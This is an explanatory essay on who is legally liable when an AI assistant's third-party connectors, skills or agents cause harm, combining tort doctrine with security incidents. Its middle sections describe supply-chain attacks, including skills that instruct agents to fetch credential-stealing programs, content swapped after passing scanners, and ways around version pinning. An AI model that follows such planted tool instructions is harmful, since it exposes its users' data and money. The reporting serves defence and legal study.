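# Who answers when an AI assistant's third-party tools cause harm

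## What an assistant borrows from other firms, and the legal terms

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers or carries out requests made in ordinary language. It relies on a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model can only write on its own, so the assistant needs tools to look up train times, read a calendar or turn on the heating. Outside firms make and run many of these tools.

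Those tools sometimes fail, and someone gets hurt or loses money. The victim will often seek compensation from the firm whose name is on the assistant, since it is easy to find and able to pay. Whether that firm owes anything is a matter of private law. Courts have had few chances to rule on AI assistants, so much of the answer has to come from their long experience with people who get their work done through others, such as freight brokers who hire hauliers.

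The *assistant maker* is the firm that puts an AI assistant together and offers it under its own name. The *tool supplier* is the outside firm or person who makes or runs a tool the assistant uses.

### How an assistant uses a tool

A tool call is an exchange of messages between the model and the ordinary software around it. The weather example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, has five steps:

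1. The assistant's software sends the model the user's question about the weather in Paris, along with a list of available tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and the inputs it takes.
2. The model responds with a request that names the weather tool and gives Paris as the location.
3. The software runs the tool with that input and gets a result, say 25 degrees.
4. The software sends the result back to the model, together with everything that came before.
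5. The model writes an answer for the user, or requests another tool, in which case the cycle repeats.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that "the model never runs anything on its own". It emits a request, and other code does the work. The model never receives that code, only a description of the tool and whatever result comes back. For an outside tool, the supplier usually writes the description as well as the code. If the description says "closes the garage door" but the code opens it, nothing in the exchange reveals the mismatch until the door moves.

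By default, the model determines when to use tools and how many to use. OpenAI lets developers override this by requiring a particular tool, restricting the model to a shorter list or switching tools off. So the assistant maker can control which tools are available even when the model selects among them.

OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes permission settings that also give users some say, ranging from asking every time to allowing all actions. ChatGPT allows low-risk actions unless another setting overrides this. Asking the user helps less than one might expect, because someone who approves "close the garage" has no more information about the code than the model has.

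### Search engines, connectors and other firms' agents

A search engine gives the assistant text. The assistant's maker may run the search itself, as Anthropic does for Claude's web search, so that only the web pages come from outside. Search generally causes harm through a reader who believes something false and either acts on it or thinks worse of the person it concerns.

A *connector* is software that lets an assistant read from or act on an outside service, such as a mailbox or a set of door locks. It can cause damage even if no one reads the assistant's output. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how language models communicate with outside systems. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C. Under the design in Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, a supplier offers its data or tools through a program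 called an MCP server, and AI applications connect to it as clients. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July.

Product names vary. Early connectors for ChatGPT were called plugins, and the word has since returned with a broader meaning. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a plugin as a package that can combine connected apps with written instructions for a task.

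The supplier normally keeps control of a connector after the user has connected it, because the code runs on the supplier's own servers. Anthropic warns Claude's users that a connector's developer can change its tools at any time, and some suppliers have used that power to steal. ChatGPT gives companies partial protection. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, when a company's administrator approves an outside server, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs until the administrator reviews an update. But the supplier can still change what a tool does without changing its name or inputs.

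An assistant can also use another firm's *agent*, a program that plans and carries out a task over several steps, often with tools of its own. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant manager's agent that needs an ingredient urgently. It uses MCP to read the restaurant's stock list, and requests the ingredient from a supplier's agent through A2A, a standard for passing work between agents. The supplier's agent decides how to complete the job, and may suggest a substitute, ask for more information or call several internal tools.

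According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses A2A, a client receives a task number, progress reports and a card describing the remote agent, but doesn't see the agent's tools or plan. An assistant maker whose product calls such an agent may therefore never learn which connectors the agent used. In legal terms, using a connector looks something like using an instrument, while calling an agent looks more like hiring a contractor who brings their own instruments. The comparison is loose, since the agent is a program and only the firm behind it could be a contractor.

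### The legal terms

A *tort* is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages. *Introduction to Tort Law*, a university textbook, sorts torts into intentional, negligent and strict liability torts. Tort law matters here because many victims have no contract with the assistant maker. A contract between the maker and the supplier cannot settle an outsider's claim either. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz writes that such contracts "do not bind consumers or regulators", in an analysis covered by PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

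*Negligence* is the tort of carelessness. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* sets out the usual requirements: the claimant has to show a duty of care, a breach of it and resulting harm. The standard is reasonable care, so a firm that tested its software sensibly and still let a fault through has not been negligent, however bad the consequences.

*Strict liability* does not require proof of carelessness, but a person who sues over a product normally still has to prove that it had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that American courts usually apply strict liability to harm from products and negligence to harm from services. Software has features of both. Gabison and Xian expect AI agents to become more like services as they grow more autonomous, while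 other scholars they cite want strict product liability because AI systems are so opaque.

*Vicarious liability* is legal responsibility for another's wrong because of one's relationship to them, without any fault of one's own. The standard case is an employer whose driver runs someone over on the job. A *principal* is a person or firm that has another do work for it. Principals are not normally vicariously liable for an *independent contractor*, someone hired to produce a result who decides for themselves how to do the work. Courts look at the contract and at how much control the principal exercised. For most of their analysis, Gabison and Xian assume enough control to trigger vicarious liability, which is a large assumption for a connector that runs on a stranger's server and that the stranger can change at any time.

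An AI system cannot itself be the wrongdoer, because it is not a person in law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, took this position in its final statement on AI harms, which Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises. A firm can be vicariously liable for another person's negligent misuse of AI, but not for the conduct of the AI itself. In California, PYMNTS reports, a state law has since January 2026 stopped people and firms that built, altered or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by blaming the harm on the AI. An assistant maker in a California court would presumably gain little by arguing that the model picked the tool.

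When several defendants are liable for the same harm, *joint and several liability* lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them. *Recourse* is the payer's right to recover some or all of the money from the others. Joint and several liability puts the risk that one defendant cannot pay on the other defendants instead of the victim. If two firms are equally to blame for a loss of 10,000 euros and one is bankrupt, the solvent firm pays the full 10,000 and has a claim for 5,000 against a firm with no money. If each firm owed only its own share, the solvent firm would pay 5,000 and the victim would go without the rest.

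*Pure economic loss* is lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. If a lorry breaks down and blocks the street, a nearby shop's lost sales are purely economic, whereas the repair bill if the lorry hits the shop follows from property damage. Courts in common-law countries are wary of negligence claims for pure economic loss, partly because one careless act can cost many people a little money each. In England the claimant generally needs a special relationship with the defendant, for instance because the defendant gave the claimant advice and took on responsibility for it.

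### The maker's own fault, or someone else's

Gabison and Xian distinguish a principal's primary liability, which comes from its own failings, from its secondary liability, which comes from its relationship to the wrongdoer. Primary liability covers hiring someone without reasonable checks and failing to supervise them. Vicarious liability is a form of secondary liability. The type of liability determines what the victim has to prove and whether the maker can defend itself by showing that it took care.

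If a supplier was careless but the assistant maker was careful, a claim based on the maker's own fault fails, because the maker can use its review records to show that it acted as a reasonable firm would. Those records are irrelevant to a vicarious claim, which depends only on whether the supplier committed a tort and whether its relationship with the maker makes the maker liable for that tort. The contractor rule makes the second point hard for the victim to establish.

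With the facts reversed, the supplier took every reasonable precaution but a fault still got through, and the maker did nothing for weeks about complaints from users whose doors were opening by themselves. The vicarious claim against the maker fails because the supplier committed no wrong, but the claim for the maker's own negligence has a good chance. Under strict product liability, the case would depend on whether the connector is a product, whether it was defective and which firms in the chain are liable for it, regardless of how careful either firm was.

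The basis of the claim also affects recourse. A maker that paid only because of its relationship to a careless supplier can usually try to recover the full amount from that supplier. If the maker was careless too, it normally has to bear a share.

### A garage door, some recordings and 3,000 euros

The following case is invented. A family uses an AI assistant to run its house. A small firm supplies the home-control connector, which works the garage door and stores the family's camera recordings and payment card details. One night the firm sends out an untested update. The next evening a parent asks the assistant to make sure the garage is shut. The model calls the right tool with the right input, but the new code swings the door open instead, hitting a passing neighbour and breaking her wrist. The update also wipes the family's recordings and exposes the card details on the open internet.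 Thieves find them and take 3,000 euros, which the bank does not refund. The firm has hardly any money and no insurance. Lawyers call such a defendant *judgment-proof*.

The neighbour suffered a bodily injury, the kind of harm tort law compensates most readily, and she never agreed to any terms of use. Compensation for the recordings is harder to get because they had no market price and legal systems differ on whether lost data count as damaged property. The stolen 3,000 euros are pure economic loss, and the update led to that loss only through a deliberate crime by strangers.

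The connector may have reached the family in any of four ways:

1. **The assistant maker built it in.** It came with the assistant, and the family never chose it.
2. **The user picked it from the maker's reviewed directory.** A *directory* is a list or store of connectors. In Claude's directory a "Verified" label means that Anthropic tested the connector's tools for quality and compatibility, though the company states that this "isn't a security audit". "Picked" can be a generous word for what the user did, since Anthropic also has Claude suggest directory connectors in the middle of a conversation.
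3. **The user added it by typing its web address.** The technology is the same as for a directory connector, but nobody at the assistant maker has looked at it, and Claude never suggests connectors of this kind, according to Anthropic's *Directory vs custom*. In ChatGPT the user must first tick a box under a risk warning, as OpenAI describes.
4. **Another firm's agent, called by the assistant, used it.** The maker's product chose the agent at most, and the agent chose the connector. Disputes over chains of agents from different vendors had not fully arrived by June 2026, in the account that PYMNTS gives.

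All four routes involve the same faulty code and the same three losses, but they differ in who chose the connector and how much the assistant maker knew about it. Which routes make the assistant maker answerable, and for which losses?

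## The Postmark connector and the ClawHub skills: malicious tools and how they are vetted

The supplier in the garage door case was careless, but other suppliers publish tools in order to steal. Security firms have documented two such cases in detail: an email connector from September 2025 and a wave of add-ons for the agent OpenClaw in early 2026. Recovering money from a thief with an invented account name is even harder than recovering it from a small firm without insurance, so victims who want compensation have to seek it from the firms between them and the thief.

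### The email connector postmark-mcp

Postmark is a commercial service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 a package named postmark-mcp appeared on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. It was an MCP server that let an AI assistant send email through the user's Postmark account.

The package's name was misleading. Postmark says it neither developed nor authorised the package and had not published an MCP server on npm before the incident. It did keep code for one in a public repository. According to Koi, the security firm that exposed the package, the publisher copied that code and uploaded it to npm under the same name. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the publisher's account, "phanpak", maintained 31 other packages. Koi describes the developer as a software engineer who used his real name and had a record of legitimate projects, so a user who looked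 him up would have found nothing alarming.

Nobody seems to have reviewed the code before users installed it. Koi complains that MCP has no built-in security model and that companies' vendor checks miss tools that programmers install themselves.

The tool worked as promised up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that made the publisher a hidden recipient of every outgoing email, including any password resets, invoices or internal memos. The assistant could not detect this, because it sent each email and received the usual confirmation. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also identifies 1.0.16 as the version where the tool's behavior changed.

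*Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, an analysis by the security firm Snyk, dates the package's first version to 15 September and its last, 1.0.18, to 17 September. The whole series of clean versions therefore took about two days, and the publisher probably planned the theft from the start. The package was gone from npm by 25 September. These dates don't fit Koi's account, which describes trust slowly earned and then betrayed, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. Anyone can produce a long version history in a couple of days, so it doesn't establish a track record.

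Estimates of the damage are rough. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, which is compatible with Koi's figure of 1,500 a week for a package that existed for about ten days. Koi guessed that a fifth of a week's downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Download counts include downloads by automated systems and by people who try a package once, so the true numbers could be much lower.

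Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour at version 1.0.16. When Koi asked the developer about it, he didn't reply and deleted the package from npm. But copies that were already installed kept forwarding mail. Postmark advised users to remove the package, search their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email in that period. None of Koi, Snyk or Postmark mentions compensation.

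This connector reached users by a route most like the third of the four, in which the user adds it by hand. But many of the victims had not chosen to use it. A customer whose password reset passed through the package did not know it existed and had no contract with anyone who might have checked it.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, often with access to their files, email and accounts. Users extend it with *skills*, which are folders containing a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent loads a skill when a task requires it. Unlike a typical connector, a skill runs on the user's machine with the user's full permissions.

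ClawHub is OpenClaw's own store for skills, so this incident is closer to the second route, the maker's directory. But in January 2026 the store did almost no reviewing. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, anyone could publish a skill if they had an account at least a week old on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. On 31 January seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, and Koi made the attack public the next day. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of his own OpenClaw agent, and validated each finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign.

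Most of the malicious skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers or video summarisers. Their instructions listed another program as a requirement, and that program was malware that stole passwords, browser data and wallets. A few skills hid the harmful code inside functions that otherwise worked. One was disguised as a weather tool and sent out the file where the agent stored its keys to paid services.

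In the main campaign, the user normally had to follow the instructions before anything happened. A defendant would call that the user's own carelessness. That argument is not very strong against people who are used to installing extra components, and Antiy thinks the attackers were counting on that habit among programmers.

By 16 February, Koi's count had risen to 824 malicious skills, in a store that had grown to over 10,700. Antiy had already counted 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February, a higher figure because it included packages no longer available in the store. These came from 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 1,067 of them.

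It is less clear how many users the malicious skills reached. Antiy found 60 malicious packages that were still available, with 14,285 downloads between them, but gives no download total for the rest. Removal was also incomplete. After ClawHub took down one skill on 3 February, Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* found an active variant with nearly 100 installations.

OpenClaw's maintainers removed skills by hand and added a button for reporting them. A skill is now hidden automatically after three different users report it. As with Postmark, neither Koi nor Antiy mentions anyone compensating the victims.

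### Larger incidents later in 2026

The case with the most installations occurred in July 2026 on skills.sh, a directory run by the software company Vercel. The directory lists more than a million skills, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the case almost day by day.

On 2 July someone cloned Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a look-alike name. The clone's skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July as exact copies of the originals. On 11 July, when the skills were already among the day's ten most popular, the clone's publisher changed a setup guide they referred to so that agents would fetch and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. By 2 August the whole family of skills had over 1.7 million recorded installations. Zenity Labs warns that this is not a count of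 people, because the skills refer to one another and the counter adds them all up, and it does not know how many victims there were. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of its report.

The same attacker also uploaded two packages to PyPI, the main public store for Python code. Outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious, partly because a harmful sentence in a setup guide is harder for a scanner to recognise than a harmful program. Still, the comparison would make it harder for a directory to argue in court that faster detection was impossible.

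Zenity (2026) described another skill that was installed more than 250,000 times and went undetected for several months. It did so in a press release announcing its own scanning service. Most firms that find malicious tools sell protection against them, which is a reason to treat their estimates of harm with more caution than their technical findings.

Coding assistants have had similar problems. In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* on an extension in the marketplace for the coding tool Cursor. The extension gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a remote connection to it.

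### How many tools are flawed, and how many are malicious

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected skills from two community stores in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 of them using fixed rules and a language model. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills, and in 5.2% they found patterns that they thought strongly suggested malicious intent, such as disguised code or hidden instructions. Skills that came with scripts had about twice the odds of a vulnerability.

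But "vulnerability" here includes code written to steal, careless code that someone else could exploit, and merely risky habits, such as asking for more permissions than the task needs. Liu, Wang and colleagues write that their method cannot reliably tell these apart. Of the skills made for security testing, 67.4% counted as vulnerable, partly because such tools are supposed to do things that look dangerous.

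A second study separated malice from carelessness by running the suspicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, took 98,380 skills from the same two stores in January 2026. The procedure had three steps:

1. They searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate on an isolated machine baited with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. This left 762.
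3. Two of the researchers examined those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

That is 0.16% of the sample, about a thirtieth of the 5.2% that appeared malicious a month earlier. A skill that reads a stored password may be stealing it, or just using it to log in to the service the skill was made for. One attacker accounted for more than half of the 157. The total is best read as a minimum, because the researchers ran only skills that had matched a pattern, and a skill that waits before doing harm could pass a test with a one-minute limit.

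Other counts of malicious skills vary widely. *Technical Report* (2026), an analysis of threats in the skill ecosystem, examined several thousand skills from major marketplaces. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports the security company ESET's figures from a much larger sample. The shares in the table are calculated from the published numbers.

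| Count | Source of the skills | Examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | ClawHub | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |
| *Technical Report* | major marketplaces | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | not specified | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | two community stores | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

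The high figures come from one store during the weeks of one attack. Across larger samples, fewer than one skill in 200 was malicious. A user's risk can still be higher, because people don't pick skills at random. The fake Paperclip skills were a handful among a million, but they were on the list of trending skills.

The best recent data on connectors concern carelessness. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the open internet for MCP servers in July 2026, confirmed 640 and actively tested 414. The tests found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, which would affect about one server in six if no server had more than one. Padilla also found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, the standard way for a user to grant a program access to an account. That figure sounds worse than it is, because a server that only provides public information may not need a login,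 and others may use another kind.

Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers online in one round of measurements had disappeared three days later. Some may just have moved, but a victim trying to find out who ran a connector and what its code did on the day of the accident might already be too late.

By these numbers, careless suppliers like the one in the garage door example are far more common than malicious ones like the Postmark thief. But the two overlap, because many careless flaws do no damage until a criminal finds them, which is how the family in the example lost 3,000 euros. The victim can then sue the supplier even though the thief is unknown, and a court has to decide whether the crime breaks the link between the carelessness and the loss.

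### What makers check, and what they disclaim

ClawHub changed its rules within days of the attack. Since February 2026, VirusTotal, a malware scanning service, has checked every skill. According to The Hacker News (2026), the store automatically approves skills that the scanner rates benign, puts a warning on those it rates suspicious, and blocks downloads of those it rates malicious. It also rescans all active skills every day in case one has become malicious. OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that scanning is "not a silver bullet" and that cleverly hidden instructions may slip through. In its own announcement, OpenClaw called scanning "one layer" and promised more.

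Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, monitored ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the store had not blocked. One escaped detection because its file was too large for the scanners. Another received a "Pass" in the store's audit even though it used almost the same false installation instructions as the February campaign. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it added NVIDIA's analysis tool as a further check.

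Two of the five contained no malware in the usual sense. One claimed to compare banks and brokers but steered users towards products that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency so that the operator could buy a new token before everyone else. Virus scanners are badly suited to detecting this kind of financial dishonesty. The victims' losses would also be purely economic, which makes a negligence claim against anyone other than the publisher harder.

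Stricter scanning can also flag harmless skills. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, gathered 238,180 skills and compared the scan results from three stores. The scanners flagged 46.8% of the skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, a spread too wide to reflect only differences in the skills. The researchers then took 2,887 flagged cases in which the skill belonged to a larger software project and checked whether its behaviour made sense as part of that project, after which only 15 still looked suspicious.

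A store that blocked everything its scanner flagged could lose nearly half its items, most of them probably harmless. If it only attached warnings, users would soon learn to ignore them, because they would appear on about every second item. Checking the surrounding project would reduce false alarms, but it might not have caught the fake Paperclip skills, which came inside a complete copy of a legitimate project. That copy was new, which could have exposed it, and Holzbauer and colleagues include a project's age in their score.

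Anthropic's "Verified" label for connectors isn't a security audit, so in one respect it offers less assurance than ClawHub's scan. Anthropic's documentation for skills leaves the vetting to the user. Liu, Wang and colleagues quote its advice to "install only from trusted sources" and to "thoroughly audit untrusted skills". A programmer might manage an audit, but the family with the garage door could not, nor could most people who use an assistant to avoid technical work.

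OpenAI's risk warning for connectors that a user adds by hand also leaves the judgement to the user. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a skill, once approved, can keep its permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. They use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what people approve and what a skill does.

Such statements can help a maker defend itself against claims by its own users, who had fair notice that nobody had checked the tool for malice, but not against a claim by the neighbour with the broken wrist, who never saw them. A maker accused of negligence can point to its review of a tool as evidence of care. But reviewing and listing a tool also associates the maker with it, which may count as consent to its integration under EU product law.

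### Changes after review

Nearly all of these checks cover a tool at a single point in time, and the tool can change afterwards. An inspector would have been right to approve version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp, but that approval would have given no protection against the next version.

Vetting depends heavily on who hosts the code. ClawHub hosts the skills itself, so it can scan the copy that users will download. Skills.sh, as Holzbauer and colleagues explain, is an index of skills stored in other people's repositories. A publisher can edit the repository while the listing, its popularity and its apparent good record stay the same, as happened with the fake Paperclip skills. Holzbauer and colleagues also found seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over, affecting 121 listed skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installations.

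Hosting a copy doesn't solve the problem if the copy tells the agent to read something elsewhere. The security firm AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a harmless test skill that contained a link. AIR swapped the content behind the link after the skill had passed its checks. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own account, reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraces the episode from public records on GitHub. The biased financial adviser on ClawHub also fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's site each time, so a daily scan of the skill's own files would show no change.

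One defence is to *pin* a tool, so that the user's software accepts only one exact version. Two findings from 2026 show that pinning can fail. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Corelight, pinned MCP servers still silently pulled in new versions of other people's code that they depended on. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in four major coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini, that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one despite the pin. No store could fix this flaw, so users had to update the agent itself.

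That flaw was in the makers' own products, so a victim's claim would concern the maker's care in writing and fixing its software. The victim would not need any rule holding makers responsible for their suppliers.

When a connector runs on the supplier's server, the assistant maker has no copy of the code to pin. ChatGPT's frozen snapshot would not have helped either, because the update that led to the neighbour's broken wrist did not change the tool's name or inputs. A review at the time of listing would have shown that the connector closed the garage door when asked. To catch the fault, the assistant maker would have had to retest the connector in the single day between the update and the accident, or require the supplier to announce updates in advance.

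## A driver and a brake mechanic: the American rule on contractors

In an American court, the neighbour with the broken wrist would start at a disadvantage, because a principal is generally not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor. The usual citation for this rule is section 409 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Restatements are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. They don't bind courts, but judges often adopt them. The Restatement (Second) calls the principal an "employer", even though the contractor is not an employee.

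In the California Supreme Court's *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993), Justice Kennard gave two traditional reasons for the rule. The first is that the principal has no right to control how the contractor does the work. The second is that the work is the contractor's own business, so the contractor is better placed to absorb the cost of accidents, for instance by including safety measures and insurance in the price. The same court added in *Sandoval v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2021) that people typically hire contractors because contractors can do the job more safely than the people hiring them. In *Van Fossen v. MidAmerican Energy Company* (2009), the Iowa Supreme Court worried that principals would otherwise have to become experts in their contractors' trades just to check that the contractors took ordinary precautions.

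These reasons apply fairly well to a connector. The supplier writes the code, the assistant maker often never sees it, and a firm that specialises in home control should know more about garage doors than a firm that trains language models. The argument about cost is weaker, since the supplier in the example has hardly any money and no insurance. Courts had the same problem with insolvent builders and made so many exceptions that a Minnesota court in 1937 thought the rule mattered mainly as "a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions".

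### Maloney v. Rath

The California Supreme Court relied on one of those exceptions to decide *Maloney v. Rath* (1968). Kathleen Maloney was waiting at a traffic light in a left-turn lane when Ramona Rath turned into the lane behind her. Rath pressed the brake pedal, but the brakes failed and she hit Maloney's car.

A hydraulic hose had burst. About three months earlier, a mechanic at Pete's Chevron Station had completely overhauled the brakes and fitted the hose so that it rubbed against the right front wheel. Two weeks before the accident, he repaired the car after another collision but did nothing to the brakes. A qualified person who inspected them would have noticed the rubbing, but Rath could not have, and the brakes gave her no warning.

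California law required cars to have working brakes, and a driver who broke that rule was presumed negligent. Rath rebutted the presumption by showing that she had acted as a careful person would, and she won at trial. On appeal, Maloney asked the court either to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures or to hold that a driver cannot delegate the duty to take reasonable care of the brakes.

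Chief Justice Traynor, writing for the majority, rejected strict liability. It would have been easy to apply to Rath, but he thought the next case might be harder. For example, if one car's brakes failed, and its driver would have pulled the handbrake in time had the stoplight on the car ahead worked, it would be unclear who was strictly liable to whom. Negligence law had rules for such accidents, and Traynor thought only the legislature could replace them without years of confusion.

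The majority accepted Maloney's other argument, so Rath had to pay for her mechanic's carelessness. This differs from strict liability because the victim can recover only if somebody was negligent. In the companion case, *Clark v. Dziabas*, the California Supreme Court (1968) let another car owner try to prove that his brakes were defective when he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection afterwards would not have revealed the defect. If he proved both, neither he nor his mechanics had been careless, and he had not breached his duty.

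The California Supreme Court relied on two sections of the Restatement in *Maloney*. Section 423 covers activities that threaten "a grave risk of serious bodily harm or death" unless someone maintains the equipment carefully. Section 424 covers safeguards that a statute or regulation requires for the safety of others. Traynor then gave four reasons for putting the loss on the car's owner:

- She benefits most from the car's use.
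- She selects the mechanic, so she can insist on one who is able to pay and demand that he reimburse her.
- Her liability insurance is properly a cost of her own driving.
- Careful maintenance of cars is extremely important to the public.

One of the seven judges dissented.

### Three groups of exceptions

In *Clarifying the Peculiar Risk Doctrine*, Welsh (1988) counts 24 exceptions in sections 410 to 429 of the Restatement. They fall roughly into three groups, shown here with the sections that matter most for assistants.

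| Basis of liability | Examples | Whose carelessness the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's own fault | careless instructions (410), careless selection (411), failure to provide for special precautions (413), careless use of retained control (414) | the principal's |
| Duties that cannot be delegated | safe condition of land (422), maintenance of dangerous equipment (423), safeguards required by law (424) | the contractor's |
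| Work with a special inherent danger | special precautions (416), dangers inherent in the work (427) | the contractor's |

An assistant maker's review records would help it only against claims in the first row. The California Supreme Court's *Toland v. Sunland Housing Group, Inc* (1998) explains that the Restatement puts the other two groups under the heading "Harm Caused by Negligence of a Carefully Selected Independent Contractor". Those two groups overlap, since the Restatement also describes the duty to take special precautions as one the principal may not delegate. Freight brokers have faced many claims over careless selection. Courts have also developed a separate non-delegable duty towards people in the principal's care, such as schoolchildren. The neighbour was not in the assistant maker's care, so she would need to rely on another rule in the table.

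### Work that is dangerous in itself

In the English case of *Bower v. Peate* (1876), a landowner hired a contractor to demolish an old house and build a new one with deeper foundations. The digging undermined the ground supporting the house next door. The court made the landowner pay, because a person who orders work that can be expected to harm a neighbour cannot escape responsibility by having someone else do it. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 1862, in the case of a passer-by in Chicago who fell into a hole that a landowner's contractor had left uncovered in the pavement.

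American courts developed these decisions into the doctrine of *peculiar risk*. The California Supreme Court explained in *Privette* that the doctrine protects outsiders if the contractor can't pay. When neither the principal nor the victim did anything wrong, courts thought it fairer to put the loss on the principal, who wanted the work done. The principal can then recover the money from the contractor if the contractor is able to pay.

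A danger is "peculiar" if it is recognisable, comes from the work itself and calls for special precautions. Despite the name, it need not be unusual or unusually great. The principal is not liable for *collateral* negligence, which means carelessness in some detail of the work that has little to do with its inherent dangers. Welsh gives the Restatement's example of a contractor who is hired to dig a hole and uses explosives. If the principal had no reason to anticipate explosives, the contractor's careless use of them is collateral.

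Courts have struggled to apply this distinction. In a 1915 California case, painters were raising a platform up the side of a building when an unsecured bucket of paint fell from it and hit the plaintiff. The court treated the painters' carelessness as collateral. Welsh points out that the Restatement later used the same facts to illustrate a danger for which the principal does answer.

*Privette* narrowed the doctrine in one respect. Franklin Privette, a schoolteacher, hired a roofing firm for a duplex he owned, after checking its references, its licence and its insurance for workers. A foreman told one of the roofers, Jesus Contreras, to carry buckets of hot tar up a ladder. Contreras fell and was badly burned. Since 1962, California had allowed a contractor's injured employees to sue the property owner, but the court unanimously ended that. Contreras could claim workers' compensation,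 an insurance scheme that pays injured employees regardless of fault. The scheme also protects the employer from further claims, so if Contreras had won his suit, Privette could not have recovered anything from the roofing firm, and a blameless owner would have paid more than the firm that caused the accident.

None of this applies to bystanders, who aren't covered by such a scheme. In *Sandoval*, the California Supreme Court confirmed that when a contractor injures an unrelated outsider, courts mainly want the victim to be compensated. So *Privette* would not bar the neighbour's claim, although it might bar one by an employee of the connector's supplier.

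Other courts define dangerous work more narrowly. In the New York Appellate Division's *Deitrich v Binghamton Road Electric, LLC* (2026), a dealer hired a haulier to deliver a 14-by-20-foot shed, and the side of the shed struck a construction worker at a road junction. Four of the five judges held that hauling oversized loads is not inherently dangerous, even though it requires a special permit. The driver allegedly failed to watch where he was going and crossed into the next lane, which could happen in a vehicle of any size. The Iowa court in *Van Fossen* was just as strict, requiring a danger that remains in the work "when properly done".

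Under a Restatement comment quoted by the dissenting judge in New York, a principal who hires a contractor to haul ordinary goods is not liable if the contractor fails to inspect his truck's brakes, but a principal who hires him to haul giant logs is liable if he fails to anchor them. Rath was liable for bad brakes in *Maloney*, but she was driving her own car, while the truck belongs to the contractor. An assistant maker would argue that an outside connector is like the truck because it belongs to the supplier. The neighbour would reply that the connector is part of the maker's own product, as the brakes were part of Rath's car.

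### Retained control

A principal who keeps control over part of the work can be liable for using that control carelessly. Section 414 of the Restatement states this rule, and the California Supreme Court quotes it in full in *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002). The liability is for the principal's own fault, so the victim has to show what the principal could have done and carelessly failed to do.

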